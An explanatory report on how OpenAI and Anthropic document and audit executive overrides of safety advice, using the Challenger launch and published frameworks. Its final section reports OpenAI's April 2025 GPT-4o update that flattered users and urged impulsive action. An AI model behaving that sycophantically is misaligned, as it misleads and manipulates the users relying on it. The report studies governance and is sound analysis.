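# How frontier AI labs record and audit decisions to overrule their safety staff

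## What counts as overruling safety staff

Frontier AI labs are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their safety staff, who may be individuals or internal committees, assess what harm a new model could do and advise on whether and how to release it. Executives make the decision, which normally stands even if safety staff disagree. Whether anyone can later hold the executives to account depends on what the company wrote down, whom it told, and who reviewed the decision afterwards.

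### From test results to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company reviews a model before release. Staff run evaluations to test what the model can do, including whether it could give a person with basic scientific training real help in making a known biological weapon. The results go in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, the SAG also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could come about, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work, and the risk that remains despite them (residual risk).

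The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. The chief executive or a designee receives the recommendation, makes the final decision, and accepts the residual risk on the company's behalf. Management also briefs the board's Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, as OpenAI announced when it made the committee independent. The committee can review decisions, and the full board can reverse them.

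Anthropic divides the work similarly. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft a risk assessment, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Ordinarily, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, learn of the decision afterwards.

An override occurs when someone with the authority to decide departs from what safety staff recommended. Accepting residual risk is not enough to count as an override, because every release of a capable model involves some. An executive who overrides OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) breaks no rule, and the decision may well be right.

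Checking an override therefore takes two kinds of audit. A procedural audit establishes whether the company followed the required steps, such as sending the committee its reports, getting the right person's signature and telling the board in time. A substantive audit establishes whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence available at the time, whether or not the release later caused harm. An executive can follow every step and still release a model that no careful person would have released, or skip the committee and still make a sound decision. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year and confines it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

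### Five ways past a recommendation

A hypothetical lab has a model almost ready for release. Its safety committee finds that the model can guide a beginner through growing a dangerous pathogen, and that the filter meant to block such requests misses one in five. The committee wants to delay the release for a month while engineers fix the filter.

Suppose a safety committee recommends waiting a month before releasing a model. In an **open rejection**, the chief executive reads the recommendation, replies that a month is too long, and releases the model on Monday. The file then contains both the committee's objection and the executive's decision to release.

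**Acceptance with weaker conditions.** The chief executive agrees that the filter needs work, but releases the model on Monday to paying customers only and promises a better filter by the end of the quarter. The company announces that it has taken the committee's advice. This is untrue, because the committee wanted the filter improved before the release. The difference is easy to see, but only if someone compares the written advice with the written decision.

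**Bypass.** A product manager classes the model as a minor update to an older one that the committee has already cleared. The committee never sees the model, so it makes no recommendation that anyone could reject. An auditor won't find this by searching the file of recommendations and has to check the list of releases for missing reviews.

**Changing the rule.** The company rewrites its safety rules to cover only models that could help experts design new pathogens. The committee's finding still holds but no longer triggers any action. Companies often revise their rules for ordinary reasons, so this form of overruling is hard to identify. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI dropped an earlier promise not to release models above "medium risk". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic substantially rewrote a policy that had once committed it to pause if its safeguards were not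 ready. Neither revision is evidence that anyone overruled a particular recommendation. To suspect that, one would need to know which models were awaiting a decision when the rule changed.

Safety staff can be pressured before they file a recommendation. For example, a week before the committee's report is due, the head of product tells its chair that the launch date cannot move and asks her to prove that the filter will fail in practice. She can't, and the committee files a recommendation to release, which the chief executive approves.

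When an executive openly rejects safety staff's advice or weakens their conditions, the written advice differs from the written decision. This record exists only if the company requires staff to file their advice before the decision and the executive to answer in writing. If the executive bypasses staff, there is no advice on file. If the executive successfully pressures them, the advice on file matches the decision, as it would if the committee had honestly changed its mind.

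### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after a night of freezing weather. Hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters, the shuttle broke up, and all seven crew members died. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the accident, took testimony from the people on both sides of the argument that preceded the launch, so readers can follow the decision almost hour by hour.

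A contractor, Morton Thiokol, built the boosters, and managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised Thiokol. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program, was above Marshall in the launch chain, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, was above Aldrich. Rubber O-rings sealed the booster joints. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold would stiffen the rings and make them slower to close the gap when the motor lit.

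On the evening of the 27th, the engineers put their case to Marshall by teleconference. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest previous launch, with the O-rings at 53°F (12°C), had left soot between the rings that the engineer Roger Boisjoly described as black as coal. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, presented the recommendation not to launch below 53°F.

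Marshall's managers did not like it. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager there, said he was "appalled" but would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, disputed the reading of the data and, at some point that night, complained that with such a limit NASA might not be able to launch until April. The engineers' case did have weaknesses, since a launch at 75°F had also shown soot and Boisjoly could not quantify his concern when asked.

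Thiokol asked for a five-minute break from the call and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again, using photographs and a sketch, until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, said they needed to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision. Boisjoly testified that nobody polled the engineers and that none of them had spoken in favor of launching.

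When the call resumed, Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president in charge of the boosters, read out a rationale for launch. Marshall's Stanley Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Thiokol faxed a copy signed by Kilminster.

At about 11:30 that night Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich. They talked about rough seas, in which NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes, and briefly about ice. They did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy explained the omission by saying that the question belonged at his level and had been resolved there, and that no launch rule required a waiver. Before dawn he and Reinartz told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that it was settled. Lucas was outside the launch chain and did not pass the information on. Aldrich, Moore, the launch director Gene Thomas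 and the director of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known.

This testimony came after seven deaths and deserves some discount for that. Senior officials also knew something about the problem. Moore had heard about O-ring erosion the previous summer, along with an assurance that a change in testing would take care of it. The Rogers Commission still concluded that a launch would have been highly unlikely had the decision-makers known all the facts. *Power to Explore*, NASA's own history of the Marshall center, observes that the commission's emphasis on Marshall's poor communication is an interpretation, although one that has dominated discussion of the accident since. The advice sent up the chain of command is clearer than who deserves the blame: the contractor's written advice was a signed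 recommendation to launch.

So the override looked like agreement to NASA. Hardy had said he would not go against Thiokol, which meant the launch could go ahead that morning only if Thiokol changed its advice. It is hard to prove that pressure caused the change. Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider. Mason testified that Marshall's remarks made little difference to him, and the private meeting produced an argument that had not come across earlier, based on tests in which O-rings with large pieces cut out still sealed. On that account, managers looked at the evidence again and changed their minds.

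Lund, however, testified that Thiokol had always had to satisfy Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening found itself trying to prove that they were not. The Commission found that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". In similar cases, a switch in the burden of proof is a more useful sign than raised voices. Reviewers can find it in the documents if these preserve the questions managers put to safety staff as well as the answers.

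NASA's own safety staff had no part in the argument because, as the Rogers Commission noted, no one thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. Long before that night, rule changes and managers' failure to follow the remaining rules had reduced the warnings reaching the shuttle program office. In 1983 NASA cut back the requirement for project managers to report flight safety problems to that office. The safety director at the Johnson Space Center submitted the change himself, to streamline the paperwork. After bad erosion on a flight in 1985, Marshall imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying, which Mulloy then waived for six flights in a row. Marshall was still required to tell the program office about such constraints, but it did not. The readiness paperwork for Challenger was several inches thick and did not mention the O-ring problem.

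A second dispute that morning is a borderline case. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, worried that ice on the launch pad could strike it. The president of its shuttle division told his managers to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell considered a launch unsafe. At the meeting with NASA, they said only that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. Aldrich did not take this as a recommendation against launching. The Commission called the decision to launch questionable, but it did not conclude that NASA had overridden a recommendation, because it could not identify a clear one. An objection has to be a plain no before anyone can be said to have overruled it. If safety staff are never asked "go or no-go?", many statements as unclear as Rockwell's will end up in the record.

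### Why executives keep the last word

OpenAI explicitly rules out a veto for the SAG, though giving safety staff one would be a possible response to Challenger. Leadership can decide without the committee, so the committee cannot "filibuster". Boisjoly, one of the strongest opponents of the Challenger launch, did not ask for a veto. He told the Commission that he would never take away "any management right to take the input of an engineer" and then decide.

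The usual reason for giving an executive the final say is that the executive answers for the model's benefits, the customers waiting for it and the company's survival, as well as any harm it does. Safety staff answer only for the harm. Nobody blames them when a harmless model goes unreleased, so they have reason to lean toward caution, and companies may want them to. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating models as having crossed a capability threshold when the company could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. This is a sensible way to decide when to add safeguards, but if safety staff had a veto, it would let them stop a release because proof of safety was missing.

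Caution of this kind produces false alarms, and a hypothetical example shows how much they matter. Suppose that 2 releases in 100 are dangerous, and that safety staff object to both of them and, mistakenly, to 10 of the 98 safe ones. A veto then stops 12 releases to prevent 2 disasters, which is worthwhile if one disaster does more harm than five needless delays. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Five delays are minor compared with losses on that scale, so false alarms alone do not defeat the case for a veto. An executive with the final say would do better than a veto only by distinguishing the 2 dangerous releases from the 10 safe ones, and it is not obvious why the executive would be better at that than the people who ran the tests.

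Delay can do harm beyond lost business. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace for everyone. This argument is convenient because every company can make it about the others, but it could still be true in a particular case.

On the other hand, a company can usually make up for a delay but cannot undo a catastrophe. Executives also feel the most direct pressure to meet a launch date. Advisers without a veto may not be independent either. OpenAI's leadership, for example, appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and can reject their recommendations.

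Challenger itself is the strongest evidence against a veto, though. On the night of the 27th, Thiokol came close to having one, since Hardy would not recommend a launch over its objection. As a result, the people whose refusal would have counted became the target of the argument. A formal veto at an AI company could have the same effect. Instead of openly rejecting the safety staff's advice, which leaves two documents that disagree, executives could quietly pressure the staff to change it, so that the documents match. Leaving the decision with executives is therefore defensible, but only if they have to make it knowingly and under their own names, and if someone above them can stop it in time.

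An override record states what safety staff recommended, what the executive decided instead, and why. An executive who has to set out the advice and answer it must read it before deciding. Aldrich and Moore never had to do this before the Challenger launch. The record also shows who is responsible for overruling the advice. Kilminster signed the fax recommending launch, but no document recorded who chose to set the engineers' advice aside.

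The remaining use of override records is to learn from them, which requires someone to compare them. From the tenth shuttle mission through the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, more than half the flights had eroded O-rings or gas leaking past them in the type of joint that failed, but nobody had put the figures side by side. Once someone did, Marshall's quality director told the Rogers Commission, "the data just jumps off the page at you." A company that kept its override records in one place could count how often its objectors had turned out to be right, which is the most useful number in the debate over a veto.

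## What the companies' published rules require

A company can count its overrides only if someone is required to record them. If an AI lab has such a requirement, it should appear in the lab's frontier safety framework, the published rules by which a company assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. These documents mostly cover dangerous capabilities and the protections against them. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the rules about decisions fill only a page or two. A reader can check whether they specify who advises, who decides, what someone must write and who receives it, and whether they require an executive who rejects the advice to record why.

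An auditor would care most about the executive's reasons. If the file contains the advice and the decision but no reasons, the auditor can confirm that an override took place. But to judge whether it was reasonable, the auditor would have to guess which evidence the executive believed and which they discounted.

### Who advises and who decides at OpenAI

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was preparing another version in August 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, an assessment of a new model, still linked to the April 2025 version.

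Executives choose the chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and the chair makes any final decision the group needs. If most members think a filter is too weak but the chair thinks it is adequate, the SAG can still recommend release. The framework does not require a record of the other members' views, so anyone who later reads the file may see only that the SAG agreed with management.

OpenAI also asks the SAG to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is reasonable in a business, but it means the SAG makes some concessions before the executive sees its recommendations, so any recommendation the executive rejects was probably already modest.

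The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only staff use them. It also requires a new review when a new feature or form of access makes an existing model's reports out of date, or when a small update turns out to be unexpectedly capable. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG decides. This is a reasonable safeguard against a product manager classifying a new model as a minor update, but only if someone raises the question with the SAG. OpenAI ordinarily requires no further safety measures when engineers fine-tune, compress or distill a model that fell below the danger thresholds (distilling means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one), so somebody outside the SAG has to notice if the result is more capable than expected.

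OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is supposed to review every deployment that the company's framework covers, but leadership can also decide without the SAG, which makes it hard to tell whether a bypass broke the rules. If a chief executive released a covered model before the committee had met, one auditor could call it a breach of the review rule and another could call it a legitimate use of the exception. OpenAI explains the exception as a guard against filibusters, which suggests that it was meant for a committee that stalls, not one that nobody consulted. The framework does not require leadership to record when and why it went ahead alone, although such a record would settle most of these disputes.

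OpenAI's framework calls a model's capability "High" when it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm. A High model must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and the framework has no procedure for waiving this requirement. Under these rules, an executive who receives a finding that the safeguards fall short can launch the model anyway only by rejecting the finding and judging the safeguards sufficient.

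So an override at OpenAI will usually be a different judgment of the evidence, which is harder to trace than a waiver. Investigators could count the flights for which Lawrence Mulloy waived the shuttle's launch constraint, but a chief executive needs no waiver to rate a filter more highly than the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) does. If nobody records that judgment, an auditor can't tell whether the executive honestly disagreed about the test results or decided to ignore them.

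The framework also leaves management largely free to decide who runs those tests. The first version, from December 2023, set up a Preparedness team as well as the SAG, according to the summary in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The decision-making rules in version 2 assign duties to the SAG, leadership, and the board and its safety committee, but not to a Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Disbanding the team would not by itself have breached the rules on who decides, but it could weaken the SAG's advice, since the SAG depends on other people's reports.

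### Must OpenAI's leadership give reasons?

OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that reach its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), along with the SAG's decision and reasoning. Because this commitment doesn't cover the executive's response, an auditor would find the test results, the recommendation and the reasons for it, but no response from the executive unless the executive had chosen to write one.

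The framework's appendix on decision-making makes leadership responsible for making the final decisions, "informed by" the SAG's recommendations, and for funding the work. Neither duty requires leadership to write anything. The SAG must supply a rationale with its recommendations, but leadership doesn't have to give one when it overrules them.

Ordinary employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation on a model's capabilities and safeguards, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. An employee could detect an override this way, for example by reading that the SAG wanted a stronger filter and seeing that the model was released with the old one. But employees have to think to ask, get only a summary, and aren't told why leadership disagreed.

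OpenAI's promise to publish comes closest to a duty to give reasons. For major deployments, the company undertakes to release the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations, its "reasoning for the deployment decision" and any other context that was decisive. But a company can give its reasons for releasing a model without mentioning that its own committee wanted to wait. In the case of the leaky pathogen filter, OpenAI could truthfully write that the filter stopped four in five dangerous requests and that the company was monitoring for the rest, and readers would not learn of the objection. OpenAI may also redact or summarize what it publishes to protect safety or intellectual property.

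The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require reports from leadership, so it could find out the reasons for an override it already knew about.

OpenAI has a stricter rule for lowering the safeguards it requires of itself in response to another developer. It may do so if that developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to back up that claim. The rule covers the general requirements in an area of risk, but not decisions by leadership to reject the SAG's advice about a single model, which are likely to be more common.

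Version 2 does not require OpenAI's leadership to record why it rejected a recommendation. Leadership may well do so in practice, but it could stop without telling anyone.

### The written justification of May 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how it meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, and the new document refers readers to the old one for the details of who decides on deployment. The new document adds that, before deploying a model, OpenAI documents "a justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold.

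The conditions are the most useful part because they record what the justification for a release depends on. Suppose OpenAI justifies a release by assuming that attackers would need weeks of expert effort to get around a filter, and six months later somebody posts a method that takes ten minutes. If OpenAI wrote that assumption down beforehand, it is clear that the original reasoning no longer holds, and an auditor can check how quickly the company noticed.

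The newer document's requirement for a written justification also covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does. It includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A release could therefore need a written justification even if it posed no risk that the Preparedness Framework would count as severe.

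The justification still falls short as an override record. Recommendations from the SAG and outside experts are supposed to inform it "as available and appropriate", but the wording doesn't require the writer to mention any disagreement with them. If leadership has used its power to decide without the SAG, there may be no recommendation to consider. OpenAI also doesn't specify who writes or signs the justification.

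A short amendment could fix this by requiring the justification to quote the SAG's recommendation, respond to it and carry the signature of the person who decided. The justification would then effectively be an override record.

### Feedback and approval at Anthropic

Anthropic has no standing committee like the SAG. Its process is set out in version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 8 July 2026, and centres on the Risk Report, a published account of the risks its models pose and why the company has gone ahead regardless. Internal experts draft the report, then the company asks other staff to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. It usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of carrying out the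 policy. Those two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what the company will do next. Anthropic promises that they will then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

Under the final step, if an engineer comments that a test badly underestimated what the model can do, the comment should reach people who outrank the chief executive without their having to know about it and ask for it. OpenAI's framework does not provide for this, so the SSC may have to request such comments.

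But the engineer's comment is a criticism of a report. Nobody in this process has to recommend that Anthropic release the model or hold it back, and without a recommendation there is nothing to override. If three reviewers each call the evidence for a safeguard thin, and the chief executive and the RSO approve the report anyway, it is unclear whether the approval overrules anyone. The reviewers may have thought the evidence was thin but good enough. Rockwell's managers left the same uncertainty about the ice on Challenger's launch pad. Anthropic could remove the doubt by asking each reviewer directly whether to proceed.

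Reviewers' comments can also be lost when a report is revised in response to them. Anthropic may use the feedback to improve the report, which is sensible. It revised its wording on this point in April 2026, in a set of changes it called mostly clarifications. If the drafters only partly accept an objection, they might add a sentence about a test's limitations but leave the conclusion unchanged, and the finished report would then appear to have addressed the criticism. Readers need the original comments to see what the reviewer wanted. Under the policy, "internal feedback" goes to the board, but the policy doesn't specify whether that means every comment verbatim or a summary.

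The chief executive and the RSO do not have to answer the comments. They must share their decision, and the Risk Report must explain whether the company believes the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. This explanation gives reasons for going ahead, much like those OpenAI publishes. A board member could therefore read a sharp criticism alongside a confident conclusion that does not address it.

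Anthropic makes an exception for the argument that its models add little danger because other developers' models are dangerous anyway. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the LTBT must explicitly approve the Risk Report. This requirement puts a check on the argument that a company under competitive pressure would find most tempting. The policy does not specify who judges whether the argument's role was "major", though the chief executive and the RSO would presumably judge this first.

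#### If the two approvers disagree

Anthropic gives the final decision to its CEO and its Responsible Scaling Officer, and has no published rule for what happens if they disagree. The natural reading is that both must approve, so either can block approval. That would give the Responsible Scaling Officer something close to a veto, which OpenAI does not give its Safety Advisory Group.

The RSO is "a designated member of staff", but the policy contains nothing about who designates the RSO or who can remove them. A chief executive with the power to replace the RSO would not need to persuade an RSO who disagreed. The RSO also interprets the policy, so on paper the RSO could have to decide what it requires when the chief executive disagrees with the RSO.

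A disagreement could also go unrecorded. Suppose the RSO refuses to approve a report on Monday, meets with the chief executive during the week, and approves it on Friday. The RSO may have learned something in those meetings or may have given in, but either way the board receives a single joint decision. Reporting any initial disagreement to the board, with a few lines from each side, would take almost no effort and would reveal the kind of reversal that Thiokol's managers made during their half hour off the call.

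#### Decisions between Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model. Between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approves relevant development and deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments. If Anthropic publicly releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, it must also publish an analysis of that model's risks. If it concludes that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

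However, Anthropic requires the steps that protect critics (the call for internal comments, the joint approval and the prompt delivery of feedback) only for the Risk Report, not for these separate analyses. If a powerful model came out two weeks after one Risk Report, the board might not receive staff comments on it until the next report, unless they came up in a briefing. The company may follow the full procedure for important launches anyway, but the policy doesn't commit it to doing so.

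Anthropic's rules require each Risk Report to revisit decisions to use certain powerful models internally that no report would otherwise have covered. The report must discuss how the company made those decisions and whether they still appear reasonable in light of noteworthy new information. Such a requirement is rare in these documents because it covers the quality of a decision as well as the steps followed. As a substantive audit, it has two weaknesses. The company judges its own decisions, and it does so with hindsight, whereas a fair judgment of an executive depends on what the executive could have known at the time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the review before internal deployment and another containing a review of the risk assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which is a new kind of critic but hardly an independent one.

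Anthropic shares its Risk Report widely by corporate standards. At least 200 employees receive it unredacted, and all staff with regular clearance receive a minimally redacted version. Until July 2026, the policy promised everyone with regular clearance the unredacted report. Anthropic restricted access because that group was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive. The policy doesn't promise staff access to comments on the report, so an employee who objected can't easily find out how many colleagues did the same.

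### Changing the rules on the record

Outsiders can spot a rule change only if the company publishes the old wording, the new wording and the date of the change. Anthropic does this better than most. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company publishes the new text no later than the day it takes effect. It has kept a changelog through nine versions, five of them between February and July 2026.

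An entry from 14 May 2025 shows how much readers can learn from such a log. It concerns ASL-3, a set of protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Some of these protections guard against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that anyone could use to run a copy. A footnote listed the thieves whom Anthropic did not promise to stop. According to Anthropic's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), the footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the ASL-3 protections.

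Anthropic gives its reasons in the changelog. It argued that the danger from weapons comes from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, which is more likely to happen because someone finds a way around them than because someone steals the model. Few employees could steal it, so they hardly affect the risk. For a model able to automate AI research, the worry was sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't depend on theft either.

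A critic could reply that one thief is enough, since anyone could use a stolen model posted online, with no safeguards. Whether that reply succeeds depends on how likely such a theft is. Reasonable people could disagree about this, and they can debate it because Anthropic published its premises. The eight days are a reason to ask who requested the revision, whether the company's security staff supported it, and whether Claude Opus 4 would have met the standard under the old footnote, but readers can't answer those questions from the timing or the changelog.

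Anthropic has also published its own lapses. In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, it reported four areas in which it had fallen short of the letter of the rules. These included finishing one round of evaluations three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full capabilities. For each lapse, the company explained what had gone wrong and what it was doing about it, and it judged the danger minimal. This is close to what a good override record would contain, although Anthropic described none of the four as a case of managers rejecting advice. The company responded to the late evaluations by extending the deadline from three months to six. Its reason was reasonable, since short deadlines had led to rushed testing, but an auditor who read only the new policy would not learn that the company had missed the old deadline.

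At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, which leadership can reject, as it can any other SAG recommendation. Version 2 of the framework came with a list of twelve changes. In one entry, OpenAI explains that it dropped the risk levels "low" and "medium" because they had played no part in how it operated the framework. Fortune reported that the promise not to release models above medium risk was also missing, but the list has no separate entry for it. Someone relying on the list could mistake the removal of that commitment for a change in terminology.

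OpenAI's rules for changing its newer Frontier Governance Framework are tighter. It presents material changes to both the SSC and the board of its Irish subsidiary, and publishes them with its justifications within 30 days. OpenAI could therefore release a model under a changed rule and explain the change up to a month later, whereas Anthropic has to publish a new rule by the time it applies.

The Astra model strained OpenAI's process for revising its Preparedness Framework. Above "High", the framework has a "Critical" level for models that create a new kind of threat. In version 2, OpenAI committed to halting further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by August 2026 Astra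 was close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks and the rewrite was under way. eWeek added that OpenAI had paused its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold, and set out the safeguards this required.

The pause is evidence that OpenAI took the level seriously. A procedural auditor would still want to know when staff first advised that Astra might be Critical, when OpenAI settled on the safeguards, and when each stage of work on the model stopped or resumed. If work continued before the safeguards were settled, the auditor would ask who allowed it and why.

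### SaferAI's grades for twelve companies

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI publish their own frameworks. The widest comparison comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades twelve companies' documents against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria adapt established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks and governs the people involved. The paper supports each grade with quotations, an explanation and a suggested improvement.

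The grades were low. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers calculated that an imaginary company that copied the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median. On governance it would score 75%, against a median of 20%, a wider gap than in any other area. The researchers suggest that one reason is that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while the methods for analyzing AI risk are still being developed. This is encouraging for anyone designing an override procedure, because a rule such as requiring an executive to reply to a memo doesn't depend on new scientific discoveries.

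Two of the governance results, on risk executives and internal audit, bear directly on who challenges management. Anthropic scored 75% on having a dedicated risk executive, for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25% each for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. The other eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and xAI, scored zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, the unit that checks whether the rest of the company is following the rules. In a company without such a unit, nobody may be responsible for comparing the safety staff's advice with management's decision.

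A company that scores zero for a risk executive may still have people who object to decisions, and OpenAI's SAG does part of that work. Anthropic's high score may be too generous, because the RSO approves the risky decision together with the chief executive and is then badly placed to challenge it.

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development, and that it is unclear who has the final decision or a veto. OpenAI and Anthropic are fairly clear on this point, since each names the person or pair who decides. Where a company names nobody, an override is almost impossible to trace. If a launch goes ahead after safety staff recommend a delay, each executive can sincerely believe that another made the decision.

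The study has limits, most of which are acknowledged in the paper. It graded only what companies had published, so they got no credit for private procedures, however good. It checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and the scoring called for judgment. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote this one, so companies could fairly ask whether another team would have chosen the same 65 criteria. The grades are also out of date, because they don't cover Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite or the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published that May.

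The companies still fall short on the main issue. A company with strong rules would advertise them in its published framework, especially now that legislators treat these documents as a way to hold companies to account. The researchers concluded that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to check on a company.

### The rules side by side

The table compares OpenAI's two documents with Anthropic's policy. The 2025 grades in the last row apply to the versions in force at the time.

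| | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic, RSP, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | The SAG, whose members and chair leadership appoints | The SAG and outside experts, "as available and appropriate" | Experts who draft the Risk Report and staff who comment on it |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a designee, with or without the SAG | As in the Preparedness Framework | The chief executive and the RSO; also the board and the LTBT if the case leans heavily on other developers' risks |
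| What someone must write | Reports to the SAG, the SAG's decision and reasoning, and public reasoning for major deployments | A justification for accepting the risk, with the conditions that would undermine it | A Risk Report explaining whether and why the benefits justify the risks |
| Who receives the advice | Leadership; employees, in summary, if they ask; the SSC, if it requires a report | No separate rule | The chief executive and the RSO, then the board and the LTBT |
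| Must the decider record reasons for rejecting advice? | No | No | No |
| Deadline for publishing a rule change | None | 30 days after a material change | The day the change takes effect |
| Grade for a dedicated risk executive, from Stelling and colleagues | 0% | Not yet published | 75% |

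## Reported cases at AI companies

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires executives to record why they rejected a recommendation, so outsiders may learn about an override when a company admits a mistake, former executives have to testify, or employees speak to reporters on condition of anonymity.

A company that admits to a bad decision has little reason to invent it, though it chooses which details to publish. Witnesses under oath risk prosecution if they lie, and the other side can question them. A named person who speaks outside court risks only their reputation. An anonymous source doesn't risk even that, so readers have to trust the reporter's checks. This ranking is only a starting point, because a sworn witness may be repeating hearsay and an anonymous source may have been in the meeting. A single case also often mixes well-supported facts with weakly supported ones.

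An unusual amount of OpenAI's history is public because Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued the company in 2024 and the case went to trial in spring 2026. Another company could overrule its safety staff just as often without making the news if nobody sued it or disclosed the decisions.

### The over-agreeable GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this habit of telling people what they want to hear sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, is the company's own account of how it came to release the update.

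Staff had used automated evaluations to score the model's mathematics, coding and conversation. They had also run safety evaluations, which could block a launch and mostly measured the harm a malicious user might do with the model. A small number of ordinary users tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. Experienced model designers also talked to it, in sessions OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks".

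OpenAI's GPT-4o update scored well and test users liked it, but some of the designers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. The company had only a few people's unease to weigh against the good results, so it launched the update. It now describes that decision as "the wrong call".

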